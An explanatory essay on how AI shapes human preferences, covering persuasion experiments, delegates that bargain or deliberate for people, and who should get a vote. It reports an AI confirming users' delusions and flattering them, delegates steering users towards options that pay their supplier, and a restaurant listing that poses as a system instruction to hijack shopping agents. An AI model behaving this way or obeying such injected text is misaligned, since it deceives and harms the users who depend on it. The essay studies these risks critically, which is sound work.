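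The best early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and companies trained later models on data that included this text. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The episode shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another. But Sydney did little harm, and people were still choosing which patterns to keep, as companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it from reappearing.

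### What a conversation with AI does to political opinions

In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* published large experiments on whether AI can change political views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the *Science* study, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

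The most persuasive model in ordinary use, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points more than the control. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence worked much better, which looks more like persuasion than like exploiting personal weaknesses. But in the most persuasive combinations, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more convincing. David Rand, an author of both studies, likewise said in Science News' *Chatbots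 spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are no more compelling than the truth.

The *Nature* study was about candidates. In its American experiment, researchers randomly assigned 2,306 participants to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The researchers ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that across the two papers, chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases.

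Fewer people changed how they intended to vote. About one participant in 10 did so in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment. The article also reports that a third of the effect on opinions in the United States remained after a month.

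### AI against expert persuaders

These results leave open whether a skilled person could have done as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and several groups of people persuaded participants on ten British policy issues. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political topic.

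| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | Six models | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but still finished about four points behind it. Among participants who at first opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent in the groups that talked to humans.

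AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its average reply was 294 words long and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which claims were false.

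The experiment also gives some idea of what persuasion costs. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £33. The AI's side probably cost pence. But the researchers also paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes. Outside an experiment, finding people willing to sit through a long political argument may be the most expensive part.

In a separate test, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

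The effects on opinion also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people rated the issues a second time. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be chance. The researchers registered the main experiments in advance but not this follow-up, so its results deserve a little less confidence, but they suggest that one conversation has only a small lasting effect.

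### What happens in ordinary conversations

Most people who talk to chatbots are asking for help, and nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them of anything. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The researchers considered a conversation disempowering if it led someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Since a transcript seldom reveals someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for harm. Another model rated the conversations, and more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

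| Type of distortion | What creates the potential for it | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong | None found |
| Actions | The user lets Claude make or script personal decisions | 0.018% |

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Milder problems were more common in some areas. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions.

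In the worst cases, Claude usually agreed too readily with what a user already suspected. Some users described ordinary events as evidence of a plot against them, Claude told them they were right, and they built on that. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and felt that the words were not their own.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. If companies trained their models to win such ratings, the models might learn to flatter people and confirm their suspicions, even if nobody intended it. Sharma and colleagues found limited support for this worry when they tested a model that Anthropic uses to score possible replies. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, choosing the highest-scoring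 replies did not much change how often the replies were disempowering.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how these users would have fared without Claude. Someone who believes in a plot, for example, may find confirmation elsewhere. The study also covered single conversations, so it would miss anyone who regretted a decision later and never told Claude.

### Opinions and basic values

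None of this research shows that AI has caused lasting changes in people's basic values, such as how much they care about fairness, freedom or their families. The experiments measured opinions about particular policies and candidates, which people can change without changing their values. A voter who supports rent control because she cares about tenants may turn against it for the same reason if she hears that it reduces the supply of housing. Sharma and colleagues looked for distorted value judgements and found none, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because they could detect a distortion only if the user recognised it during the conversation.

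A single conversation is also a poor guide to years of daily use. Parents influence a child's values over thousands of days, and no experiment with AI has lasted that long. Suppose one persuasive conversation a month moved someone's opinion by 13 points, and 60 percent of the accumulated shift faded before the next. The total shift would eventually level off at about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before the next. But nobody knows whether the effects add up like this. People might get bored, or hear the opposite case from another chatbot.

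The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the four-step argument. AI can change opinions on specific issues, and in text it can do so more than skilled people can, but most of the effect fades within months. This influence is much weaker than the parents' power over a five-year-old, but it could decide a close referendum if a campaign reached enough voters in the final week.

### If all preferences come from somewhere

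One reply to this argument is that people have never chosen their preferences from scratch, but get them from parents, schools, friends and advertisements. Kulveit and colleagues themselves point out that the modern Western emphasis on individuality and freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many past cultures. If preferences count only when nobody else has shaped them, then none counted before AI either.

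But voters can constrain a company even though other people have shaped their views, so long as the company has not shaped most of them. Other people shape jurors' opinions too, but no court would let a defendant's lawyer take a juror out to dinner, because a jury can't reliably decide against a defendant who controls what the jurors think.

It also matters whether influences pull in different directions. In the bus example, suppose two influencers each have a strength of 0.25, and one wants to spend $2 million while the other wants $18 million. Voters end up wanting

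0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 18 = 10,

so the influences cancel out. If both influencers want $2 million, voters want only $6 million. AI companies might support rival candidates, and so offset one another in elections, while all encouraging people to oppose higher taxes on AI.

The objection does reveal a weakness in the formula, which treats P₀ as a definite quantity. It may be possible to say what a voter wanted before she spoke to a chatbot, but it is much harder to say what a woman who has had AI tutors since she was four would want if AI had never influenced her, or why the answer should have any special authority. Churches and governments have also at times controlled most of what people heard, so life before AI is not a neutral baseline. It seems more promising to ask whether an influence worked in an acceptable way.

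### Four tests for legitimate influence

Each of the tests people have proposed for this gives the wrong answer in some cases. (Whether collective decisions should discount preferences that fail a test is a separate question.)

**Later endorsement.** An influence is legitimate under this test if the person approves of it afterwards. That fits good teaching, which pupils may resent until they are older. The test would also count Claude's influence as illegitimate where users sent messages and regretted them. But it could miss cases of false belief, because most of the users who showed signs of adopting false beliefs kept believing them, and some thanked Claude. An influence can win a person's approval by changing the standards she uses to judge it. Asking whether she would have agreed beforehand avoids this problem, but it would rule out much of education, since few people can foresee how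 learning something will change them.

**Full information.** A preference passes this test if the person would keep it after learning all the relevant facts. The fox's preference fails because he would give it up if he learned that the grapes were sweet, and so does that of a voter who had heard only about the jobs. But suppose a lonely man's AI companion gradually makes his friends seem tiresome, because the company that made it wants him to spend more time with it. He might learn how it did this and still prefer the companion. His preference would then pass, although most people would think that the company had wronged him. The test is also hard to apply, because nobody can absorb every relevant fact, and the order in which people hear facts may affect what they conclude.

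**No hidden purpose.** Knowing what a persuader is after can put people on their guard. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but it still changed their minds, sometimes with inaccurate claims. Disclosing the aim therefore doesn't ensure that the claims are true. A test for hidden purposes also misses influence that has no purpose, such as when a model confirms someone's delusions because earlier users rewarded agreement.

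Easy access to opposing views gives people some protection, even from a skilled and dishonest persuader. The users who believed in plots against them could have consulted doctors, friends or the rest of the internet, but this access no longer helped those who had come to treat any new evidence as further proof of the plot. People can also have fewer independent sources than they think. A voter might compare answers from five chatbots without knowing that all five run on the same company's model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that the suppliers of persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access to the models.

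The tests also differ in who can apply them. Later endorsement and full information depend on a person's own thinking, and an outsider can at best ask her again months later. A regulator could check for a hidden purpose by inspecting the instructions a company gives its chatbot, and for rival sources by counting the independent companies that supply the models people use. Rival sources seem the most useful of the four for keeping preferences a real constraint, because they make it harder for any one influencer to decide what everyone wants. This protection would weaken if one company's model became so much better that few people consulted another, or if all the suppliers wanted the same thing.

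## When AI systems choose on people's behalf

The skill that lets a company's chatbot persuade a voter could also be used for the voter's benefit. An AI delegate is an AI system that buys, bargains, deliberates or votes on behalf of a particular person. It is supposed to act on the preferences that person already has, and some people think it could give those preferences more influence than ever before.

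Many preferences have no effect today because acting on them takes too long. Suppose a phone company wrongly adds $12 to the bills of a million customers, and getting the money back takes an hour on the phone. If one customer in a hundred makes the call, the company refunds $120,000 and keeps nearly $11.9 million. If every customer has an AI delegate that checks the bill and disputes the charge, at a cost of ten cents, the company keeps nothing and has no reason to add the charge.

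*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI delegates could give everyone the kind of help that mainly wealthy people now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. The delegates could also compare the small print in contracts, find other people with the same grievance and organise a joint complaint. Obadia (2026), in a research plan for a UK government agency, similarly imagines AI agents as people's "faithful representatives". Early products exist, including one that Anthropic launched in October (Quasim, 2026, *Anthropic’s new AI agent Claude Duet can work while users are away*).

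### Pricing a noisy building site

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier describes what might happen if everyone had an AI delegate. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal that left both better off, without regulation. Governments impose general rules instead because bargaining among hundreds of people is expensive, but Krier thinks AI could make it cheap.

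Consider a noisy building site. The developer would save $30,000 by working on Sundays for a month, and 200 households live within earshot. Of these, 190 would put up with the noise for $50 each. The other ten, including a nurse who works nights and a couple with a newborn baby, would want $1,000 each. Together they would accept

190 × $50 + 10 × $1,000 = $19,500,

so a deal would create a gain of $10,500 to share. But if reaching an agreement with each household took $100 of somebody's time, bargaining would cost $20,000 and nobody would attempt it. With delegates that did the job for $1 per household, it would cost $200.

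| Developer's saving | Council allows Sunday work | Council bans it | Delegates bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Net gain of $10,500, but households lose $19,500 | No gain | Net gain of $10,300, and no household loses |
| $15,000 | Net loss of $4,500 | No gain | No deal, at a cost of $200 |

Neither of the council's rules works well in both cases. The delegates reach roughly the right result in both, without anyone at the council having to know who works nights.

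A household could still demand $10,000 and hold up the deal. Krier suggests that neighbours form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, the software makes the developer a single offer, and every household receives the same price. He thinks people would then be honest, because exaggerating would risk the deal without increasing their payment. But the nurse would need $1,000, and paying every household that much would come to $200,000, which the developer would refuse. If the club instead paid each household what it asked for, households would again gain by exaggerating, even though delegates make bargaining easier.

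Krier also proposes charging people a percentage of the price they name. At 2 percent, asking for $10,000 would cost $200 and asking for $1,000 would cost $20. This discourages bluffing, but the nurse would also pay more than her neighbours because her need for sleep leads her to name a higher price.

The example assumes that households have a right to quiet. If the developer instead had a right to make noise, the households would have to pay it at least $30,000 to stop, and quiet is worth only $19,500 to them. Work would go ahead on Sundays in both cases, but in the second the households would get nothing. Krier accepts that bargaining cannot settle who starts with which right, and leaves that to existing law and democratic politics.

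Delegates would therefore help people use their money and rights without giving them more of either. If the households were so short of cash that they would accept half as much, the developer could make the same noise for $9,750. Krier recognises this problem. He suggests settling questions such as a neighbourhood's character by equal votes instead of prices, and publicly funding delegates for people who cannot afford one. He also accepts that courts must enforce the deals and that a government can break its own promises. He hopes that public records of every bargain would make breaking them politically damaging, but they would do so only where the public can still punish a government.

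A reader of the essay objected that some obstacles to bargaining are useful. Writing a job application takes effort, which shows an employer that the applicant is interested. AI makes it easy to send hundreds of tailored applications, so each one is weaker evidence of interest. The phone company might similarly face millions of false complaints and start to reject real ones.

### Delegates in politics

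The physicist César Hidalgo proposed in 2018 that software agents, each trained on one citizen's views, could vote on laws in place of elected politicians. In a 2024 study, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo trained language models on Brazilians' opinions of proposals from the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's other opinions better than a rule that assumed each person agreed with every proposal from the candidate on their side of politics. That matters for voters who like one party's tax policy and another's schools policy but must now choose one party for both.

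The best-known experiment gave AI the smaller role of mediating between people who were present. Tessler and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2024 and called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group wrote down their opinions. One language model drafted statements that the group might accept, and another predicted how strongly members would endorse each draft. The members criticised the result, and the system revised it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and that the statements took account of dissenting views.

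*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports 5,734 participants, all UK residents. It also describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, an AI mediator may find common ground only among people who like AI.

The philosopher Volpe, whom *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites, objects to building such a system around consensus. Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Everyone in a group might endorse the statement that the council should use public land wisely, even though half want a park and half want a car park. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by Tessler and colleagues, partly answers this objection. Common ground can mean claims that people accept for the sake of discussion without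 deeply believing them, and a mediator could also report where the group agrees and where it disagrees.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) went further and let AI agents deliberate while their users were away. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It looks through the open debates on a schedule she sets and joins those where it judges it knows enough. It writes an opinion for her and ranks the statements that agents have proposed. The platform then combines the rankings to choose a winner. She can edit or withdraw anything the agent has written. By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents, 140 debates and 2,404 opinions.

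The winning statements tended to be vague. Two AI judges rated how readily a policymaker could act on them, and the average ratings were 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale. Statements from a single model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that specific statements represent people less well, but their judges disagreed widely about this. One preferred the specific statement to a standard summary in 26 percent of comparisons, and the other in 87 percent.

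### Markets run by delegates

In markets, researchers can measure more precisely how much a delegate gets for its user. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft where AI agents for invented customers dealt with AI agents for invented restaurants. A customer wanted certain dishes and amenities, such as outdoor seating. Her gain from a purchase was

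gain = value × fit − price,

where fit was 1 if the restaurant met all her requirements and 0 if it missed any. When the market showed each agent the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible total. When the agents had to search for themselves, they did worse, and longer lists of results made this worse still. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave fast sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as the advantage of quality. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may search better.

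Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade people's real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then had $100 to trade with, and nobody could intervene. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The company also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals did not count. In two of the four, it secretly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another version. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku.

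People with stronger models got better deals, but participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. The participants were employees who had volunteered, and nobody was trying to cheat them, so the gap between the models' deals could be larger in an ordinary market.

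A more capable AI agent does not always get its user a better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that in simulated bargaining between buyers and suppliers, GPT-5.2, as the buyer, left more of the gains from trade to the seller than a weaker model did. Its training may have inclined it to split gains evenly. That could be good for society, but a user who wanted the lowest price did not choose an even split.

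Delegates that bargain too hard can also block trades that would benefit both sides. Hadfield and Koh point out that people can benefit from sending a delegate less eager for a deal than they are, and that people can set an AI's eagerness almost as they like. Suppose a bike is worth $80 to a buyer and $50 to its owner. If the buyer's delegate refuses to pay more than $60 and the owner's refuses to take less than $70, there is no sale, and the buyer and owner lose a combined gain of $30.

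### When the delegate guesses wrong

An AI agent can act in good faith and still get its user's preferences wrong. One agent in Project Deal bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. In a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees traded books through agents that had chatted with them for five minutes. When each employee and their agent ranked ten books, the two rankings put 61 percent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented.

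An AI system should get better at choosing for someone the longer it works with her, but Hadfield and Koh doubt that anyone can fully specify what she wants, just as no contract can cover every situation. They cite a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search for a partner on people's behalf. A clone can consider any number of other clones, but if people differ in enough ways, small errors in how the clones represent them add up. People then find better matches by meeting just two others in person.

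Mistakes can also affect what firms produce. Suppose 500 people prefer tea, 500 prefer coffee, and delegates buy the wrong drink for 100 of them. If 50 tea drinkers get coffee and 50 coffee drinkers get tea, sales are still 500 teas and 500 coffees, and farmers grow the right amounts. But if everyone's delegate runs on a model biased towards tea, and all 100 mistakes give tea to coffee drinkers, sales are 600 teas and 400 coffees. The same number of people get the wrong drink, but farmers now plant too much tea. Consumer sovereignty would weaken even though people still owned all the money.

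### When the delegate serves its supplier

Most people will get a delegate from a company that wants to earn money from it. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of markets with AI agents, predicts that users will accept somewhat worse decisions in return for less effort, while firms design the agents and look for ways to profit from them. Suppose a traveller would be $10 better off at one hotel than at another, after accounting for price, but the second hotel pays the delegate's supplier a $15 commission. The supplier gains if the delegate books the second hotel, and the traveller may still have a pleasant stay.

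Krier expects competition to keep agents loyal, because users will quickly identify disloyal ones and abandon them when switching is very easy. Project Deal gives some reason to doubt this. Its participants did not notice a difference of more than a tenth of the average price, even when they saw the results of all four markets side by side. Competition works only against disloyalty that users can detect, so independent testers would probably also need to compare agents by having them make the same purchase.

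Sellers can also try to mislead a delegate that is loyal to its user. Bansal and colleagues list tactics that range from invented awards to text in a restaurant's description that poses as a system instruction and orders every customer's agent to choose that restaurant. (A delegate with goals and property of its own would raise a further problem, because it might serve neither its user nor its supplier.)

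### Questions a person has not thought about

The economist Dani Rodrik describes a subtler loss in a November 2026 essay in Mint. He had believed that AI would carry out tasks while people kept control of judgement, taste and values. But whenever he asked his chatbot a question, it also told him what else to look for and suggested a different way to frame the problem. In one test, he asked for options that a president's economic advisers could present during a shortage of home carers. It wrote a memo on federal grants, Medicaid pay and visas for carers, with costs. Without being asked, it also added a political strategy for selling the programme.

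Rodrik found much of this valuable. He would like to think he would have had similar ideas eventually, but the chatbot kept suggesting them first. A good human aide might do the same, and Rodrik remained free to ignore the advice. Still, his account shows how a person's view can begin as a machine's suggestion. This differs from persuasion because he had no earlier opinion for the chatbot to change, and for the same reason no one can say it got his preference wrong.

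A person sees an AI adviser's suggestions before anyone acts on them, but a delegate may fill gaps in what it knows about her preferences and act without telling her. Low and colleagues found signs of this on the platform Habermolt. They scored the similarity of opinions within each debate, with 1 meaning identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote by themselves began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents outside the platform, which presumably ran on more varied models, scored 0.747. Longer notes on a user did not make her agent's opinions more distinctive.

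Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and those interviewees may already have held more unusual views. But the most likely explanation is that agents gave a model's standard view when they had little information about the user's. If so, 54 delegates may add little more to a debate than one chatbot would, even though the result appears to represent 54 people.

### Approving a result and directing it

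People direct a result only if wanting something else would have changed it. The users on Habermolt might therefore have agreed with every word their agents wrote without directing the result.

Suppose an AI delegate chooses a holiday for its user from 50 options, and she would happily approve 30 of them. Her approval rules out the other 20, but the delegate decides which of the 30 she takes. If it chooses the one that pays the company that supplies it the most, she still says yes. Her approval would control the choice even less if she were happy with more of the options.

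Participants in Project Deal were broadly satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. Yet telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for people's asking prices, while the choice of model had a clear effect. In Project Swap, too, the model mattered more than the instructions. People still influenced the outcome by naming their prices and deciding what to sell. Other evidence suggests that instructions can matter. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote their agents' instructions, and the results varied more than when people bargained with each other.

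How much control a person keeps also depends on how she and the AI divide the work. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation, distinguishes three roles for the AI. An adviser proposes and the person decides, a coach comments on the person's own proposals, and a delegate decides while she watches. A coach leaves her the most control over where to begin but saves her the least effort.

Nobody could personally direct every purchase and vote that an AI makes for them, and doing so would defeat the purpose of delegating. For those choices to remain their own, people seem to need at least the ability to understand what the AI did, contest it and stop the AI from acting for them.

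To understand a choice that an AI delegate made for her, a person needs to know which options it rejected, who paid the company that supplies it, and which parts of the decision came from her and which from the model. A list of purchases doesn't include this information. A delegate could mark its guesses. For example, if it wrote a paragraph about nuclear power on her behalf, it could note that she had never expressed a view on the subject and that the paragraph was its own.

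Habermolt shows the limits of a right to contest. Although the platform emails users each week about something their agent did, only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others were presumably satisfied, but the similarity of the opinions suggests that many did not look closely. When a user corrects her agent's notes, the change affects only its future contributions. She has to find any similar mistakes in past debates herself, and there are more of them if the agent has been busy.

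The delegate should often ask the person it represents before acting. Suppose answering takes a minute of her time, which she values at $1, and the delegate has a 10 percent chance of being wrong if it doesn't ask. It should ask whenever a mistake would cost her more than $10, so it could buy ping-pong balls by itself but should check before buying a snowboard. This rule works only if the delegate can accurately estimate its chance of being wrong. Habermolt's agents were supposed to join only the debates they knew enough about, but their opinions still sounded alike. On political questions where she has no view, the delegate could abstain until she forms one.

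A person can dismiss her AI agent only if she can find another, give it what the old one knew about her, and use it on the same websites. Pattison and colleagues report that platforms often block agents, and that in a case Amazon brought against the AI company Perplexity, a US court is moving towards requiring the platform's permission as well as the user's. A shop could then admit only its own agent. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent, which would have to identify itself and the person it acts for. Under their proposal, platforms could restrict agents only to prevent specific harms, and only as far as necessary.

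Switching suppliers would change little if the new delegate filled the gaps in the same way, as the outside agents on Habermolt seem to have done. She would then have to make some choices without any delegate, which may be difficult for someone who has not read a contract or followed a political debate in ten years.

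## Whose preferences should count

An AI delegate can vote on someone's behalf only if that person has a vote. Most democracies give one to nearly every adult citizen, but many once excluded people because of their wealth, sex, race or education. Highly capable AI could reopen the question of who should have a say, because many citizens would no longer produce anything that others would pay for. It might also lead to new minds with some claim to a vote.

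### The boundary problem

Suppose a region with 1 million voters belongs to a country with 10 million. In the region, 60 percent of voters want it to become independent, as do 20 percent of voters in the rest of the country. Independence wins if only the region votes, but loses if the whole country votes, with 2.4 million votes out of 10 million. A vote on which electorate to use would not settle the matter, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in it.

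A group cannot vote on who belongs to it without first deciding who can vote. The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983. Even if the group's later votes are fair, its decisions depend partly on an earlier choice that nobody made democratically.

Letting existing voters decide who else can vote also biases the decision against newcomers, since each new voter slightly weakens everyone else's vote. The philosopher Robert Goodin gives an example in a paper in Bowman's collection *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022). Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832 gave many middle-class men the vote, a workers' newspaper hoped these men would then help workers get it too. Instead, once the middle-class men had the vote, they wanted to preserve institutions they had been inclined to attack.

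When the people who make a decision are not the same as the people who live with it, one remedy is to give more people a vote. David Miller, another philosopher in the collection, points out that a country could also change the area where the decision applies, or which matters the group may decide. For example, Oxford's city council decides about rubbish collection but not about health services, and this is not obviously undemocratic.

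### Membership by history or nationality

The simplest answer is to keep the groups that history has produced, such as nations. Miller thinks the best units are those likely to promote political equality and solidarity, which often means existing states. People seem more willing to accept losing a vote and to pay taxes that support strangers when they think of themselves as one people. Solidarity would matter even more in an automated economy, where most people might live on taxes that a few owners paid.

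But membership has largely been the result of conquest, inheritance and exclusion. If past membership were enough to justify present membership, the all-male electorates of most countries in 1900 would have done nothing wrong by keeping women out. Miller doesn't go that far, since he accepts that people may redraw boundaries where this would make democracy work better.

If nationality decides whose preferences count, outsiders have no say in whether they can become members. The philosopher Michael Walzer considers the power to admit and exclude people central to a nation's self-determination. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) objects that Walzer takes for granted who the "self" is. He imagines two states and five groups of equal size. Groups A and B want to live together without the others. They also want group C to join D and E, as C does, but D and E want to live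 only with each other. If D and E control their own border, they can keep C out, even though three of the five groups want C to be let in. Abizadeh compares C to the Jewish refugees aboard the *St. Louis*, whom Cuba and the United States turned away as they fled the Nazis.

### Everyone who must obey

The all-subjected principle holds that everyone who must obey a decision should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave an early version, limited to adults. States make people obey by threatening to fine or imprison them, and the best argument for the principle is that a vote gives people some protection for their freedom against whoever makes these threats.

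Abizadeh adds that coercion subjects a person to another's will even if it leaves her plenty of good options, as a generous master might leave a slave. An enlightened autocrat might pass just laws, but they would still lack democratic legitimacy because the people subject to them had no part in making them. On this view, people who lived as comfortably as well-kept dogs would still have grounds to object to being under another's will.

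The principle condemns the exclusion of women and supports votes for immigrants who settle permanently. It also protects citizens who do no paid work, since they have to obey the law like everyone else. But Abizadeh uses it to reach a much less familiar conclusion:

1. A state must justify its coercion democratically to everyone it coerces.
2. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, through guards, detention and deportation.
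3. Foreigners should therefore have a say in how a state controls its borders.

He concludes that citizens and foreigners should control borders jointly, unless a democratic institution that represents both hands control to individual states. No such global institution exists.

Miller has replied that a border guard does not coerce people, because he only prevents them from doing one thing and leaves their other options open. This is more convincing for a would-be tourist than for a refugee with nowhere else to go. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues instead that states owe a democratic justification only to people who are involuntarily and indefinitely subject to their coercion. That would explain why tourists get no vote although they must obey local laws. States might still owe a justification to someone who has spent ten years in a camp because no country will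 admit her.

Goodin argues that the principle would extend the vote much further than its supporters expect. The United States, for instance, makes some acts of terrorism and drug trafficking crimes wherever they happen, so nearly everyone on Earth is subject to some American law. Miller answers that a law does not shape a person's life if she would never have thought of breaking it. Where such laws do reach too far, he thinks states should stop making them and rely on agreements with other countries. If he is right, the principle covers roughly a country's long-term residents.

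It also misses some people who seem to deserve a say. Miller's example is a residents' association that plans to plant trees and repaint buildings. The association gives nobody orders, but people who live there should surely be able to take part. The gap could be more serious with AI. An American law that lets companies sell cheap AI services abroad does not require a call-centre worker in Kenya to do anything, even if she loses her job as a result.

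### Everyone whom a decision affects

The all-affected principle would include her, since it gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Its appeal is clearest when a country builds a nuclear power station next to its border with another. People on the other side would share the danger, and living in a different country seems a poor reason to ignore them.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it is hard to apply, because who is affected can depend on who votes. Suppose a town must choose between a site by the river and a site on a hill for a data centre. People downstream will be affected only if the town chooses the river, but its choice may depend on whether they can vote. Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle must therefore include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. The town could also have considered a third site or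 a different use of the money, so the people those options might affect would need a vote too. He concluded that the principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that in an ideal world democracy could have no limit on who votes, but should still limit what they vote on. In practice, almost nobody with a vote wants to share it so widely. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so a worldwide vote on American AI policy would leave them a small minority even on the questions that affect them most.

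Miller's more basic objection is that having an interest in a decision does not always entitle someone to help make it. Job applicants care a great deal about whom a committee appoints, but they should not sit on the committee, which owes them only a fair hearing. He thinks most people outside a country are likewise owed due consideration of their interests rather than a vote.

A vote does not guarantee protection either. If a country with 5 million voters let 200,000 neighbours vote on its power station, they would have less than 4 percent of the votes. A treaty that let them block the project or claim compensation would probably help them more. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* distinguishes equal rights, such as the vote, from claims to inclusion under the all-affected principle, which it treats as proportional to people's essential interests in running and developing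 their own lives.

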